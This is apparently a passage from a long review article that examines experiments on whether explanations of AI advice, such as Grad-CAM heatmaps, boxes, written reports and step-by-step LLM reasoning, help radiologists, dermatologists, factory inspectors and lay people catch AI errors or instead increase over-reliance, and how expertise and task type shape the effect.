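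RSNA reports that physicians were more likely to agree with the AI, and spent less time considering its advice, when the AI drew a box. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust" and describe it roughly as reliance without verification. A box also makes checking quicker, so speed alone doesn't prove that the physicians skipped the check. But if they had used the box to check the AI, we would expect them to do better after wrong suggestions. They didn't, and the boxes increased simple trust even when the AI was wrong.

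The type of explanation mattered much less than whether the AI's suggestion was right. After a wrong suggestion, about three quarters of final diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. Some of these errors may not be over-reliance, because a physician can reject the AI's diagnosis and choose another wrong one. The physicians looked at each X-ray before they saw the advice, but the experiment didn't record a first diagnosis, so we can't tell how many of them gave up a right answer.

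### Words, heatmaps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) did test the AI's suggestion without an explanation. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students, most of whom were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both.

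For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was wrong 30% of the time. Participants believed they were using four different AIs, but the same network made all the suggestions. A language model attached to this network wrote the explanations. It was trained on sentences from radiology reports that link a finding to its evidence, such as the location and size of a shadow. The model received the network's suggestion before writing, so its explanations supported the suggestion whether or not the suggestion was right.

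Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only the written explanation than with only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Overall, participants agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases when they had only the written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays.

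Adding a heatmap therefore reduced the over-reliance that the text had caused. However, Kayser and colleagues report no overall advantage of a heatmap over a bare suggestion. Every suggestion named a finding, so the only AI errors tested were false alarms, and the results don't show what effect a heatmap or a text has when the AI misses a disease. Several of the differences are only just significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons.

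The heatmaps may have worked partly by making the AI look less competent. Participants estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same network. People who think less of an AI will accept fewer of its wrong suggestions, but also fewer of its correct ones. When a correct suggestion came with a poor explanation, participants were 6.6 points less accurate with a heatmap than with text.

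### When a good explanation does harm

An explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right, and vice versa. Three radiologists rated each of Kayser and colleagues' explanations from 1 to 7 for how much of its information was medically correct. This is different from faithfulness, since a text can describe an X-ray accurately without reflecting what the network computed. The team then split the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four combinations of explanation quality and verdict correctness.

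| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | "Revealing": the explanation helps to expose the error | "Misleading": the explanation makes the error convincing |
| AI right | "Confusing": the explanation casts doubt on a sound verdict | "Convincing": the explanation supports a sound verdict |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung and gave an explanation that the radiologists had rated highly. Participants were more likely to accept the suggestion with the explanation than without it. Among text-only explanations, better explanations of wrong suggestions made participants 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

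Heatmaps also lowered accuracy when their quality didn't match that of the verdict. In these cases, both misleading and confusing, participants were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. When explanation and verdict matched, text and heatmap together worked best, beating text alone by 7.1 points and the heatmap alone by 4.5. The paper gives the gain over no explanation as 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another.

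An explanation therefore helps when its quality indicates whether the verdict is right, as in the earlier calculation with plausible and implausible heatmaps. Making every explanation more accurate and fluent could even do harm if explanations of wrong verdicts improved as much as those of right ones.

In Kayser and colleagues' data, wrong suggestions usually came with much less accurate explanations, a difference participants could have noticed. But the team selected 80 of the 160 examples it annotated, partly to spread the explanation ratings as evenly as possible. The mix of helpful and harmful explanations in the experiment therefore differs from the mix a doctor would see in practice, and the small overall effect may not hold there.

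### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Longer written explanations did better in a more recent experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press summary of the study, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 patients. For each patient, they had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and they wrote their diagnosis as free text.

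The team randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4 output in one of three formats. The simplest format gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another gave a differential diagnosis, listing five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short reason for each. The third gave a detailed chain of reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The team left GPT-4's mistakes in the texts.

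| Format | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the top one, 80% for all five | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists' accuracy was 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points higher than with the list (p = 0.004). Some of this advantage may come from better advice rather than the explanation. GPT-4 was right for one more of the 20 patients with step-by-step reasoning (80%) than with the plain diagnosis (75%). Each patient accounts for five points of a radiologist's accuracy, so this difference could explain up to five of the 7.2 points. The list was at a larger disadvantage, since its top diagnosis was right for three fewer patients.

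*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists followed right advice most often when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and wrong advice most often when it came as a list. Counting right and wrong advice separately removes much of the distortion from the formats' different error rates, although the advice may still have been wrong about different patients in each format. The summary suggests that a list narrows attention to the diagnoses on it, much as a heatmap can narrow attention to the marked region.

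These results seem to conflict with those of Kayser and colleagues, whose written explanations increased over-reliance. But their texts were short and supported a prediction the network had already made. A detailed chain of reasoning contains more claims that a radiologist can check against the image and the patient's history, and a mistake in any of them is a warning that the AI's answer may be wrong. Another difference is that most participants in the earlier study were not radiologists. Neither experiment shows that the text described how the AI produced its answer.

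### A heatmap before the verdict

Most of these displays show the verdict and the explanation together. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) separated them in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*. They asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them.

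Each participant received three examinations, drawn at random from 21. They answered unaided, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and answered again. After viewing all the images of an examination, they saw the AI's classification ("pathology" or "no pathology") and its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer. The AI had done well on its test images but was right about only 12 of these 21 examinations.

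| Average accuracy | Unaided | After heatmap | After verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormal examinations | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap alone did not improve accuracy even when the AI was right, but the verdict shown after it raised accuracy by 13 points. On abnormal examinations, the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy (p = 0.015). The drop is about four points in the table but larger in the paper's text, from 65.9% to 57.6%.

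A heatmap without the AI's verdict is hard to interpret, because the verdict in this study could be "no pathology". A participant who saw a bright patch over a wrist couldn't tell whether the AI had found a fracture there or had based a "no pathology" result on that area. If she had already seen a fracture elsewhere, the patch could make her doubt a correct answer.

The experiment is weak evidence about the best order, because nobody saw the verdict before the heatmap. The verdict may have helped simply because it gave a clear answer, and it would probably have helped in either position. Participants in the study by Rainey and colleagues also used their own devices, 43% of them a mobile phone, which may explain why unaided accuracy was close to guessing. The results are still relevant to the radiologists in the mammography experiment, who opened the heatmap before the AI's suggestion in about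 half of cases, because a heatmap seen first directs the search without telling the reader what the AI found.

### Boxes, reports and doctors' preferences

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 people to rate eight ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray. They describe the participants as physicians, although 15% were medical students and only 12% specialised in radiology. The explanations were a heatmap, a box, a written report, a chatbot conversation, and the four combinations of a picture (heatmap or box) with a text (report or chatbot).

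A box with a report received the best ratings, including 4.18 out of 5 for being easy to understand. The heatmap scored 2.73, below the 3.24 for no explanation. Participants also thought the heatmap slowed them down. One reason could be that a box resembles the marks doctors make on an image, while with a heatmap they have to interpret the colours and guess where the important area ends.

Each participant also judged one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with every type of explanation. On average, half trusted the wrong diagnoses. The heatmap led to the most wrong answers, but even the popular combination of box and report led to wrong answers in 32% of cases and partly wrong ones in another 20%. The comparison between types is unreliable because each was tested with so few images. If one wrong diagnosis happened to be harder to spot, its explanation would look worse than the others.

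People can like an explanation that doesn't protect them from over-reliance. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, 78% of participants ranked the written explanation first or second out of four, yet it was the one that led to over-reliance. People also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists viewed six types of AI output, and their perceived understanding often differed from their actual understanding.

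### The grain and colour of the map

Some of the trouble with heatmaps could come from poor design, which would be easier to fix. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) tested two design choices with 16 spine surgeons and musculoskeletal radiologists, who looked for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays. All of them saw the AI's diagnosis with a Grad-CAM map, so the study compares maps with each other and can't show whether a map is better than none.

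The team first chose which layer of the network the map should come from. They compared the usual maps, from the last convolutional layer, with maps from the previous layer, which mark smaller areas. In one example, the finer map marked a bend at the front of the vertebra that indicates a rare fracture, while the usual map mainly marked a bony projection at the back that this type of fracture doesn't involve.

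Physicians were 4.1 percentage points more accurate with the finer maps than with the coarser ones. The advantage was 13.4 points when the AI reported a fracture. When it reported none, physicians were 5.9 points less accurate with the finer maps, although this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. This is probably because a precise map is most useful when there is a reported fracture to locate.

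But the finer maps and the usual ones accompanied different X-rays, nine for each type. Although the physicians rated the two sets as about equally complex, a few easy fractures in one set could still produce the result. The statistics also overstate the result's precision, because the team enlarged the sample by drawing repeatedly from the same 16 physicians. The reported confidence interval for the overall gain of 4.1 points runs from 4.5 to 5.9 points, which doesn't include the gain.

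One group saw heatmaps in the usual colours, from blue to red. The other saw heatmaps entirely in shades of red if the AI had found a fracture and in shades of blue if it hadn't. Physicians had suggested this second scheme in earlier work because they expected it to be more intuitive. Accuracy was 4.9 points higher with the usual colours, but that group also saw the AI's verdict in words, while the other had to infer it from the colour of the map. The difference may therefore have little to do with colour.

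Famiglini and colleagues don't separately report physicians' performance when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so their study is little help in judging over-reliance. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Natali and colleagues (2023) examined over-reliance in a similar setting and found that adding coloured heatmaps to an AI's predictions neither made 16 orthopaedists more accurate nor reduced automation bias.

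Adding information to a heatmap can also reduce experts' accuracy. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's output about breast cancer, starting with simple output and then adding confidence scores, a map of the tumour's location, and a more detailed map with confidence values. The same review reports that clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest display. They also found the detailed explanations harder to understand and trusted them no more.

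Step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment even though it was by far the most detailed format, so the amount of detail can't be the only thing that matters. The reasoning probably helped because experts can check its claims one by one, whereas they have to take a heatmap's confidence value on trust.

### Similar cases, arguments for and against, and concepts

Other designs are meant to make experts compare possibilities instead of just looking at what the AI highlights, but so far researchers have tested them mostly in very small studies. The 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* had a median of ten clinicians, and only six explicitly tested whether explanations make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. If ten clinicians each judge five wrong predictions, they make 50 decisions, so an acceptance rate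 of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Two of the six studies, both by Cabitza and colleagues (2024 and 2025), found a benefit. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases and had to compare them with the patient's image themselves. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, according to the review without the complacency that often comes with AI advice. The design deliberately adds effort, because a clinician who has to work out what a similar case implies is less likely to accept a conclusion without thinking.

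In the other study, ten clinicians saw explanations for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than with a display that gave a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. Ordinary explanations support the AI's diagnosis even when it is wrong, and this design addresses that weakness. If an AI wrongly reports a fracture, the explanation against that diagnosis may include the feature the clinician overlooked.

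These results are encouraging, but they come from 26 clinicians and one research group. Similar cases don't always protect people from wrong advice. In the 2024 experiment on explanation styles described earlier, example cases made people abandon more correct answers after wrong advice. In Prinster and colleagues' study, physicians compared the patient's X-ray with a typical one and still reached a wrong diagnosis in 74% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

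Another alternative is a counterfactual image, an X-ray that software has changed just enough to reverse the AI's verdict, for example from "pneumonia" to "healthy". Unlike a heatmap, it shows the viewer, beside the original, what would have had to be different. Mertes and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or to one of two kinds of heatmap. Those given counterfactual images understood the AI better, trusted it more and were more satisfied with the explanations. But the participants were lay people, and more trust helps only when the AI is right. The study is good evidence that counterfactual images are easier to understand, but it doesn't show that they help radiologists reject false alarms.

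Concept-based explanations describe a verdict in terms that doctors already use, such as the shape or edge of a lesion. The best comparison with heatmaps comes from prostate MRI, where radiologists in several studies worked on similar tasks. Ten radiologists in a study by Gulum and colleagues found heatmaps hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. A companion study, also with ten radiologists, found that the maps didn't improve lesion detection. Hamm and colleagues gave seven radiologists interactive concept-based explanations. These radiologists reported better understanding and more trust, and were more accurate when scoring how suspicious a lesion looked.

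The review takes this contrast as a sign that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. That may be true, but the studies used different designs, so the concepts may not explain the whole difference. Heatmaps that mark the wrong places are also easy to improve on. Concepts can have the same drawback as heatmaps. In another study described in the review, scores for individual concepts and comparisons with typical cases made six clinicians more confident in the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones.

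## How the user's expertise changes the effect

An explanation that mentions the edge of a lesion helps only someone who knows what a suspicious edge looks like. Participants in these experiments ranged from breast radiologists to students and hospital nurses, so differences in their knowledge could explain some of the conflicting results.

### Three meanings of expertise

Researchers call people experts for at least three reasons. They may be skilled at the inspection task, such as finding lesions on chest X-rays. They may know the wider domain, like an emergency physician who has treated many patients with pneumonia but has little formal training in reading X-rays. Or they may have experience with AI, including knowing what a heatmap shows and when a particular system tends to go wrong.

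A person can have one kind of expertise without the others. When Senoner and colleagues repeated their circuit-board task with lay people, the participants rated their familiarity with AI at about 3.5 out of five, compared with about 2.7 for the Siemens workers, who knew more about circuit boards.

### Two opposed predictions

If a heatmap helps by letting people check the AI, experts should gain more from it than novices, because they are better at judging the areas it marks.

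Experts might instead gain less from a heatmap because they have already seen what it marks. A red patch could help a novice notice a nodule she had missed. But she can't judge the marked spot herself, so a patch over healthy tissue should mislead her more easily than an expert.

These predictions conflict only when the AI's verdict is correct, since both imply that experts will cope better when it is wrong. A full test therefore needs people of different skill levels, correct and incorrect verdicts, and displays with and without the marked region.

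### Arrows for radiologists and other physicians

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician judged eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and written advice that gave the findings and a diagnosis. On four X-rays, chosen at random, arrows also pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on.

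About half of the physicians believed the advice came from an AI, and the rest believed it came from a radiologist. In fact, a senior radiologist had written all of it and placed the arrows, and six other radiologists had checked the material. The experiment therefore tested the benefit of a correctly marked location, which a real heatmap often fails to provide.

The analysis covers six of the X-rays, because one had no abnormality to mark and a technical fault removed the arrows from another. With arrows, the non-radiologists' accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' was 3.4 points higher (p = 0.12).

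The arrows may have helped radiologists and non-radiologists equally, although Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-radiologists in particular benefit. The gain was significant only for non-radiologists, but that doesn't establish that the two groups differ, and the statistical model has no term for whether the effect of the arrows depends on expertise. A rough calculation from the two p-values gives a difference of 2.3 points between the groups' gains, with a margin of error of about seven points either way.

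The radiologists also had little room to improve. The arrows seemed to help them much more on the hardest X-ray than on the others. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the other cases may have been too easy to show a benefit, or that radiologists didn't need arrows because they could already tell from the written findings where to look. Non-radiologists rated advice with arrows slightly higher (by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale), but the arrows made neither group noticeably more confident.

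The main result also depends partly on who the physicians thought was advising them. In the statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice supposedly came from a radiologist. When it supposedly came from an AI, the model implies a factor of only about 1.3, which is too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. The difference between the two factors could be due to chance, but the evidence that arrows help is weaker for AI advice than the headline figure suggests.

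### Right advice only

All the advice in this experiment was correct, and a physician's answer counted as accurate if it agreed with the advice. The experiment therefore measured only how often physicians followed correct advice. The arrows may have helped non-radiologists see the abnormality or just made the advice more persuasive.

Gaube and colleagues expect that their participants would also have accepted wrong advice, because physicians in an earlier experiment did. That experiment, reported in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine right advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two. The X-rays were the same as in the later study, but none had arrows.

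| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right on both cases with wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The last two rows are from the paper, and the others are calculated from them and from its figures for how much worse each group did with wrong advice. Radiologists were more accurate than the other physicians after wrong advice, as both predictions imply, but they were also more accurate after right advice, by a similar margin. Wrong advice lowered radiologists' accuracy by 40 points and the other physicians' by 38, so the radiologists' skill didn't make them less dependent on the quality of the advice.

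The radiologists seem to have noticed a problem with the wrong advice, which they rated one point lower than correct advice on a seven-point scale. The other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. The radiologists still accepted much of the wrong advice. Wrong suggestions have also misled mammography readers at every level of experience, according to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026).

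Even together, the two experiments can't show whether a marked region makes wrong advice more convincing to non-radiologists than to radiologists, because one included no wrong advice and the other had no marked regions.

### Lay people and circuit boards

In July 2021, Senoner and colleagues repeated the Siemens factory task with lay people living in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The lay version does include wrong verdicts, and they added a group without AI. Unlike the factory workers, the lay people could earn a bonus for finding defects.

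| | No AI | Score only | Heatmap | Gain from heatmap | Workers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 142 | 151 | 137 | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% | 6.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Defects found | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 11.3 points | 11.0 points |
| Following rate | | 92.9% | 95.2% | 2.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Overruling rate | | 65.8% | 79.1% | 13.3 points | 10.5 points |

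The lay people gained almost as much balanced accuracy as the workers. The difference of 1.4 points has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so it isn't evidence that either group benefited more. The heatmap also helped lay people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Their following and overruling rates rose by a combined 15.6 points, the same as the workers' did.

Senoner and colleagues write that non-experts typically can't use explanations as well as experts because they lack domain knowledge. But their own result is good evidence that people don't need it to benefit from a heatmap of a circuit board. A lay person may not know what a capacitor does, but she can see that the marked spot is empty and that the reference photograph shows a part there.

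The reference photograph gave the lay people much of the knowledge they lacked. No such reference exists for lungs, so the result doesn't show whether an untrained person could use a heatmap on a chest X-ray.

Of the 861 lay people who started, 117 dropped out, 152 failed the tutorial, 92 ran out of time, and the researchers excluded another 70 for obvious misbehaviour, such as approving every board. The 430 who remained were probably more careful than most lay people. The gain in balanced accuracy stays between 4.8 and 7.2 points when the researchers put back various groups of people who had finished the task. The lay experiment repeats the factory finding with new people, but its overruling rates depend on the same five AI errors.

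Expertise still made a large difference to the final result. At these rates, a lay person with the heatmap makes about ten errors on the 200 boards, twice as many as the AI makes alone. A worker with the heatmap makes about three, and the workers were the only group who improved on the AI. A factory could use the heatmap to make lay inspectors better, but it would make fewer errors by letting the AI decide without them.

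### Why novices can seem to gain more

A larger gain for novices doesn't necessarily mean that they use the heatmap better. Suppose a heatmap enables anyone to avoid 30% of the mistakes they would have made with score-only AI. A novice who was right 60% of the time would improve to 72%, a gain of 12 points. An expert who was right 90% of the time would improve to 93%, a gain of only three points. If *A* is accuracy without the map and *r* the share of errors that the map removes, the gain is

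$$\Delta A = r(1-A)$$

The novice gains four times as much because she makes four times as many mistakes. To see who uses the map better, we need to compare the share of each user's errors that it removes, or the factor by which it multiplies their odds of a correct decision. The next table shows this comparison for the physicians in the 2023 experiment and for the circuit-board task.

| | Before | After | Gain | Errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
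|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | 77.0% | 86.8% | 9.9 points | 43% | 2.0 |
| Radiologists | 88.0% | 94.6% | 6.6 points | 55% | 2.4 |
| Lay people | 81.4% | 87.6% | 6.3 points | 34% | 1.6 |
| Siemens workers | 88.6% | 96.3% | 7.7 points | 67% | 3.3 |

The last two rows use balanced accuracy. For the physicians, "before" means advice supposedly from a radiologist, without arrows, and "after" means advice supposedly from an AI, with arrows, so these gains include the effects of both the label and the arrows. The starting figure for non-radiologists isn't in the paper but follows approximately from the effects it reports.

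The non-radiologists gained more points than the radiologists, but the radiologists eliminated a larger share of their errors. These data are little evidence that marked regions mainly help less skilled readers. In the circuit-board task, the workers gained more points and eliminated a larger share of their errors, even though they started with higher scores.

The regressions in Senoner and colleagues' supplement allow a rough test of whether the heatmap multiplied the odds by a larger factor for workers than for lay people. The factor is 3.7 for workers and 1.6 for lay people, after adjustment for age, gender, education and the workers' years at Siemens. The p-value for the difference is about 0.02, but it rises to between 0.05 and 0.06 after also adjusting for computer skills and speed. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it gives borderline evidence that the workers used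 the map better.

A hospital deciding which physicians should get marked X-rays would still be right to look at the gain in accuracy in percentage points, because it reflects how many wrong diagnoses the marks prevent. If non-radiologists make twice as many errors, helping them may do more good even if they use the marks less well. The share of errors removed is also an imperfect measure of how well someone uses a heatmap, since the few errors experts make may be on images that nobody can read reliably.

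### Experience among dermatologists

Skin cancer studies compare people with different amounts of experience in the same speciality. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from moles. The images were taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation.

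The explanation named, in text, features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and outlined on the image where the AI had found them. Chanda and colleagues chose this design because a heatmap alone leaves the clinician to guess which feature in the marked region mattered.

The clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. With the explanation added, it was 73.2%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The explanation had a clearer effect on how the clinicians felt, raising their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18% across the whole group, compared with the diagnosis alone. They also agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong (67.9% of the time, up from 63.0%), although this increase wasn't significant.

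Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians with more experience in dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanation (rank correlation 0.2, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.37). Those who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained from it, while those who rarely used a dermatoscope became less accurate.

This supports the prediction that experts benefit more, but only weakly. A correlation of 0.2 means that experience accounts for about 4% of the variation in how the clinicians' gains ranked. The decline among those who rarely used a dermatoscope may also be partly due to chance. They had been the most accurate group with the AI's diagnosis alone, which is surprising given how little practice they had. Each clinician judged only about 15 images per phase, so luck may have raised the group's scores in the second phase, and the scores would then have fallen in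 the third even without an explanation.

If the pattern is real, the wording of the explanations could be one reason for it. A specialist knows what "pseudopods or radial lines at the lesion margin" means and can look for them at the outlined spot, but a clinician who seldom uses a dermatoscope may find the phrase authoritative without understanding it.

A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a larger average benefit. It tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they each judged 16 images, first with an improved AI's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. With the explanation, balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of about half an image per person, but 20 of the 76 did worse. The dermatologists' eyes paused more often when they disagreed with the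 AI and when lesions were complex, which suggests that they put more effort into these cases.

These dermatologists started well above the clinicians in the first study and still gained more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if explanations mainly helped weaker readers. But the two studies used different AIs, and in both the explanation came in the last phase, when participants had already seen the images, so some of the gain could have come from a second look.

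### Experience with the system itself

People also become more experienced with an AI by using it. In an early example, Sayres and colleagues (2019) had ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, with help from an AI's predicted grades and heatmaps made with integrated gradients. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2020 review, the ophthalmologists graded more accurately with both kinds of help than alone or with only the predicted grades. The help slowed them down at first, but they became faster and more confident as they got used to it.

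However, the ophthalmologists became less accurate on patients with healthy retinas with the AI's help. Practice had made them faster and more confident but had not protected them from this kind of error. A 35-minute experiment, like those of Senoner and colleagues, may underestimate both how quickly people can use a map and how much they come to trust it.

### Recent tests of experience

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study about finding air around the lung, cites a Taiwanese experiment that tested whether the benefit of AI depends on seniority. The most junior readers improved most, and the interaction between AI and seniority was statistically significant. This interaction concerns AI assistance as a whole, so it doesn't show whether juniors also gain more from an explanation. The 2026 study itself found that emergency medicine specialists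 gained 42.6 points on subtle cases, so senior physicians can also benefit from AI.

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) comes closer to testing explanations. Ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' cancer, first alone and then with an AI that showed how much each item of patient data contributed to its prediction. The specialists' sensitivity rose from 68% to 83%, and the other physicians' rose from 77% to 90%.

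In this study, the specialists started lower and gained more points (15 versus 13), but the other physicians eliminated a larger share of their misses (57% versus 47%). With ten people in each group, neither difference is reliable. The study also used patient data instead of images. Nobody saw the AI's prediction without the explanation, so the prediction alone might have produced the whole improvement.

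## How the inspection task changes the effect

Siemens workers who saw a heatmap overruled more of the AI's wrong verdicts, while radiologists who saw one overruled somewhat fewer, though that decrease may be due to chance. The difference between the tasks may explain these results. Workers can usually tell whether a component is missing by looking at the marked spot, but radiologists often need more than that to tell whether a shadow is a lesion. Expertise doesn't explain the results, because both groups were experts and lay people also benefited from the heatmap on the circuit-board task.

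### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only as far as they let people verify an AI's answer. They give the example of an AI that reports that a path leads through a large maze. A person who sees only this answer has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding a path. Some hard mathematical problems are similar. Finding out whether three colours are enough to colour a network of points so that no two linked points match can take extremely long, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring.

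Some checks can show that the AI's explanation is wrong without showing what the right answer is. If the path the AI draws through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have a valid one. Similarly, finding a harmless spot under a heatmap's red patch doesn't rule out a lesion elsewhere.

Whether an explanation lets a person check an answer also depends on the question. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which has the shortest path. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to one exit wouldn't help much, because the person would still have to find the other two paths, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. A partial explanation can also be useful, since drawing 90% of a path would still save most of the work.

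Fok and Weld argue that highlighted features rarely allow such a check, because wrong answers can come with plausible explanations and right answers with poor ones, as in the simulated chocolate factory. To accept a right answer despite a poor explanation, a person has to solve the problem herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies of AI advice. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did equally well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

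Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were in, so this pattern may arise largely because they classed the successful explanations as verifiable. Four of the five successes were question-answering tasks and the fifth was a maze, and none involved a heatmap or a photograph. Doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard. A factory would already benefit if inspectors did better with a heatmap than with only the AI's score.

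### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add people's motives to this argument. They treat over-reliance as a choice. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort but risks an error, while checking it takes effort and may prevent one. Their account is verbal, but a simple inequality captures its core. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, a check catches a share *d* of these errors, and avoiding an error is worth *v*, then checking pays off if its cost *c* is low enough:

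$$c < e\,d\,v$$

Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents and the AI is wrong in 20% of cases. A check that catches every error is then worth up to 10 cents of effort per case. If a right answer earns one cent, the check is worth only 0.2 cents, and most people would skip it. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes or by helping people catch more errors. A more accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile. The circuit-board AI was wrong on 2.5% of boards, so for the same reward, a check would justify only one-eighth as much effort as with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time.

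In the main experiment, 340 crowdworkers decided which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 80% of the mazes. Half of the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw the highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Half of each group worked on small and medium mazes, and the other half on large ones.

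Vasconcelos and colleagues report the effects in what appear to be log-odds. The table converts them into the factor by which the highlighted path reduced the odds of accepting a wrong exit. A factor of 1 would mean no effect.

| Maze | Odds of over-reliance divided by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small (10 × 10) | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Large (50 × 50) | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |

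The highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance in the large mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help when a task is hard, but their evidence that the effect differs between the large, hard mazes and the small, easy ones is weaker. They analysed the large mazes separately instead of testing whether the effects differed, and the interval for the small mazes is so wide that it includes the effect in the large ones.

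Follow-up experiments changed how easy the explanation was to use. When people read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), they accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for a correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

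These experiments are good evidence that people can use an explanation to catch an AI's errors. But a highlighted path is a much better explanation than a heatmap. It contains everything a person needs to check the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that it exposed every error. They acknowledge that highlighted patches of an image give less complete information and that their theory may not extend to such highlights. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed the mazes.

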